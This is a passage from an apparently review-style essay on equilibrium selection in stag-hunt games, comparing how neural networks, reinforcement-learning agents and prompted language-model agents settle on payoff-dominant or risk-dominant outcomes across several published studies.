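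Condorelli and Furlan found that their two-action networks had all three properties to a close approximation. This is unsurprising given the training method, because labels carry no information in random games, and regret doesn't change when a player's payoffs shift by an amount that depends only on the partner's action. With three actions, these properties single out one equilibrium less clearly.

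Programs designed by humans can depart from this pattern. Condorelli and Furlan describe a 2003 experiment in which groups of students wrote programs to play random three-action games and revised them over five rounds. When a game had several pure equilibria, the programs favoured the one with the highest total payoff.

### Training in a preference for payoff dominance

In *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*, Sampat (2026) tested whether early training could give networks a lasting bias towards the better equilibrium. Sampat trained two smaller networks on about 2 million stag hunts, then on 3 million random two-action games, using squared regret throughout.

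The networks played stag hunts in two stages. In the first, the payoff was between 6 and 10 for joint stag, between 1 and 3 for joint hare, and between −5 and 0 for a mismatch. These games were easy because, if both players have the same payoffs, hare is risk-dominant in only about one in 300 of them. In the second stage, joint stag gave 5, hunting stag alone gave −2, and the payoff for hare rose from 1 to 4.5. If hare gives the same payoff whatever the partner does, the chance that the partner hunts stag had to exceed 0.43 at first, and 0.93 by the end, for stag to be the better reply. The networks were already hunting stag reliably by the second stage, so stag remained the better reply as this threshold rose.

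The networks chose joint stag in 93.4% of test games after the first stage and in 99.5% after the second. Early in training on random games, this rate fell to zero. Some games went to the risk-dominant equilibrium and others to mixed play.

This is weak evidence that risk dominance overrides earlier training, because the final networks played poorly. Their average regret was 0.14 of the payoff range, compared with 0.26 for random play and 0.001 for Condorelli and Furlan's two-action networks. The results also come from a single run.

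Sampat reports that some of the preference remained in a separate set of 16 standard games. In three of them, the networks chose the equilibrium with the higher total payoff over the risk-dominant one. But in those three games, and in two more where the criteria select the same equilibrium, both players always chose the first action. Stag is also the first action in Sampat's payoff table. If the program kept that order throughout pre-training, the networks could have learned to choose the first action without learning anything about payoffs. Shuffling the order of the actions would distinguish a preference for higher payoffs from a habit of choosing the first action.

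### Foraging when hunting is risk-dominant

In both experiments, the networks can carry out either action perfectly from the start. In a larger environment, agents have to learn to hunt before they can benefit from hunting together.

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024), Yasir, Howes and colleagues trained pairs of independent PPO agents on a 5 × 5 grid with one stag and two plants. Each agent got 25 if they reached the stag together, −1 for reaching it alone and 2 for reaching a plant. An agent stopped moving after its first reward, and the episode ended when both had stopped, so each episode resembled a single round of the matrix game.

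The researchers made eight versions by fixing or randomising where the agents started, where the stag started and how the stag moved. The stag either moved at random or headed for the nearest agent. With five seeds per version, agents learned to hunt much of the time in five versions and almost always foraged in the other three.

Yasir and colleagues conclude that greater complexity pushes agents towards the risk-dominant equilibrium, but foraging isn't risk-dominant in this game. Hunting has the higher expected payoff whenever the partner hunts with a probability above 3/26, or about 0.12.

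The researchers also estimated the payoffs from play between trained hunters and trained foragers, averaging 5,000 episodes per combination. In the three versions where agents normally foraged, these payoffs give thresholds between 0.10 and 0.19. Hunting is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant in those versions, but the agents still learned to forage.

This is probably because, as in the earlier grid games, untrained agents seldom reach the stag together. If an attempt to hunt earns 25 with probability s and otherwise loses 1, its average reward is 26s − 1, which is more than the 2 from a plant only if s is above 0.115. Two agents that both head for the stag can easily succeed less often than this if the stag moves at random and they have to arrive at the same moment. Success is more likely if the stag comes towards them.

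A comparison with central control supports this explanation. A single policy that controlled both agents and maximised their combined reward failed in the same three versions. Such a policy doesn't depend on a partner's choices, so equilibrium selection alone can't explain the failure. Searches over training settings, with runs twelve times as long, didn't help either.

Temporary changes to the rewards did help. The researchers removed the reward for plants and penalized the agents 0.5 per step for the first half of training, then restored the original rewards. The agents kept hunting much of the time. Once they had learned to hunt, the low threshold made hunting easy to sustain.

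The role of complexity itself is less clear. The stag moved randomly in all three versions where agents failed, but agents succeeded in one other version where it moved randomly. That version also randomised the stag's starting position, so it was more complex than one of the versions where they failed.

### Checking the payoffs in published stag hunts

Calculating p* shows in which published stag hunts the stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant but the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. The table lists the payoffs for hunting stag together, hunting stag alone, taking hare while the other player hunts stag, and both taking hare.

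| Game | Payoffs | p* | Risk-dominant | What independent learners did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, mildest penalty | 4, −5, 3, 1 | 0.86 | hare | Rarely reached stag |
| Wang and colleagues, lowest risk, no gifts | 2, −2, 1, 1 | 0.75 | hare | Reached stag in 25% of runs |
| *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* | 4, 0, 2, 2 | 0.50 | neither | Risk-neutral agents reached stag |
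| Shi and colleagues, discussed below | 5, 0, 3, 2 | 0.50 | neither | Depended on the method |
| Yasir and colleagues | 25, −1, 2, 2 | 0.12 | stag | Foraged in three of eight versions |

In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) test their method, MGM-E-NES, which improves policies through random changes and scores each candidate partly against an older reference opponent. It reached joint stag in all 30 runs of a game they describe as high risk. This doesn't contradict the risk-dominance prediction, because the game's threshold is exactly 0.5 and so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

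The other methods in the comparison behaved as one might expect in a tied game. Optimistic gradient descent reached stag in 60% of runs, and fictitious play, in which each agent replies to its partner's past average, did so in 47%. A method that builds a growing set of best replies reached it in 23%.

Shi and colleagues also tested their method without the reference opponent, and it still reached stag every time, as did another ordinary policy-gradient method. The result therefore can't be due to the reference opponent.

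The two evolutionary versions also reached the same equilibrium of the battle of the sexes in all 30 runs. In the usual form of this game, which has the same structure as the choice between opera and football, the equilibria are mirror images, so a learner that treats the labels alike should reach each one in some runs. In both this game and the stag hunt, both players chose the first action at the equilibrium they reached, so these learners may favour that action regardless of its payoff. Repeating the stag hunt with hare listed first would test this.

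Waldner and colleagues also use a stag hunt with a threshold of one half. Most of their pairings, many of which included a simulated human, reached stag, but pairs of ordinary AI learners did not. Risk dominance again favors neither equilibrium, so the difference must come from something else, such as the learning rule or how the simulated humans value losses.

A useful experiment would keep the payoffs for joint stag and joint hare fixed and vary only what a lone hunter gets, so that p* passes through 0.5. If risk dominance decides the outcome, the share of runs reaching stag should change sharply near that point. Wang and colleagues' tests without gifts come closest to this experiment, but none of their games had a p* below 0.5.

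### Language-model agents

Experiments on language models need to distinguish models that train together from models that only receive prompts. In training, the payoffs change the models' weights, so the basins of attraction described earlier may apply. A prompted model's weights stay fixed, so its choice depends on its earlier training, the wording of the prompt and any record of past rounds in the prompt.

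Evidence on models that train together is limited. Most of the ordinary pairs that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained on an iterated stag hunt settled on hare. Risk dominance predicts this outcome when p* is above one half, but ten pairs playing one game can't show that p* caused it.

Most other studies only prompt the models, and their games often have more than two players. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four agents each broadcast one word and then choose stag or hare. Stag yields 10 if all four choose it and 0 otherwise, while hare always yields 3. Each trial lasts five rounds and starts with an empty history.

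With these payoffs, stag does at least as well as hare if there is at least a 30% chance that every partner will hunt stag. In a two-player game, this would make stag risk-dominant. With four players, all three partners must hunt stag, so if they choose independently, each must do so at least 67% of the time. Hare is therefore the better reply to partners who choose at random.

The requirement is stricter in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), where ten agents must all hunt stag to earn 20 each, and an agent that chooses hare earns 12. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if each partner does so at least 94% of the time. The agents also read in their prompt that everyone earns "far more" when the group coordinates on stag, so a high rate of stag hunting could reflect this wording as well as the payoffs.

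Prompts can also specify an attitude to risk. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) adds lines such as "You are risk averse." and measures the result as the number of hare choices minus the number of stag choices, divided by the total of 15. It treats values beyond ±0.2 as a clear tendency. This threshold is low, because a model choosing at random would exceed it about 30% of the time.

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) warns that theories of equilibrium selection don't show that language models update their beliefs as those theories assume. It also distinguishes what agents choose from what later agents are told they chose. If a corrupted message reports hare when an agent chose stag, coordination can fail even though no agent originally preferred hare.

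Ashery and colleagues' naming games also use prompted models. All the names have equal value, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance predicts which one a population will adopt.

### Do independent learners usually reach the risk-dominant equilibrium?

According to Garrido-Merchán, one reason single-agent methods can fail with several agents is that noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. The claim is well supported for two-action games in which both agents start near 0.5 and can carry out either action from the start. Log-linear learning selects the same equilibrium from any starting point, but only if the agents play for long enough.

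The claim does not always hold outside these conditions. As earlier sections showed, widely spread starting policies, hypothesis testing or several equivalent hunting actions can all lead to stag in the running game, even though hare is risk-dominant. With three actions, even Condorelli and Furlan's networks often choose another equilibrium. On Yasir and colleagues' grid, some agents forage although hunting is risk-dominant.

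Garrido-Merchán also summarises the claim by saying that noise selects the safe equilibrium, but the safe equilibrium isn't always risk-dominant. If a lone hunter in the running example gets 2.5, log-linear learning selects stag, even though hare is still safer.

### Predicting the outcome in a larger system

To predict which equilibrium a large system will reach, a developer needs a reduced game, the distribution of starting policies in that game and the learning rule. The developer builds the reduced game by choosing a few representative policies, such as hunters and foragers, playing every combination many times and recording the average payoffs. Garrido-Merchán recommends building it from checkpoints, which are copies of the agents saved during training.

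A payoff table needs to include policies from early checkpoints. Yasir and colleagues' payoffs for trained policies give thresholds below 0.2, which would wrongly predict hunting. But if untrained hunters reach the stag together in only 5% of attempts, each earns 0.3 on average, compared with 2 for a plant, and a table that includes these hunters correctly predicts foraging.

The developer then needs to know where new agents start in the reduced game. Training many networks briefly from different seeds would show how often each one behaves like a hunter. If nearly all start close to one point, it may be enough to find which basin contains that point. If they are widely spread, the basins' sizes matter too. For language models, the starting distribution also depends on the base model and the prompt, so measurements from one prompt may not apply to another.

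The learning rule can change the outcome even when the reduced game and the starting policies are the same, as the earlier comparison of gradient ascent with replicator dynamics showed. Exploration, batch size and parameter sharing can also change it, so the developer should simulate the rule the agents will use.

The final check is to compare the predicted share of runs that reach stag with the results from new seeds, which again takes many runs. In 30 runs of the example game from uniformly random starts, gradient ascent would reach stag about four times and softmax policy gradient about six times. These counts are too close to show which rule predicts better.
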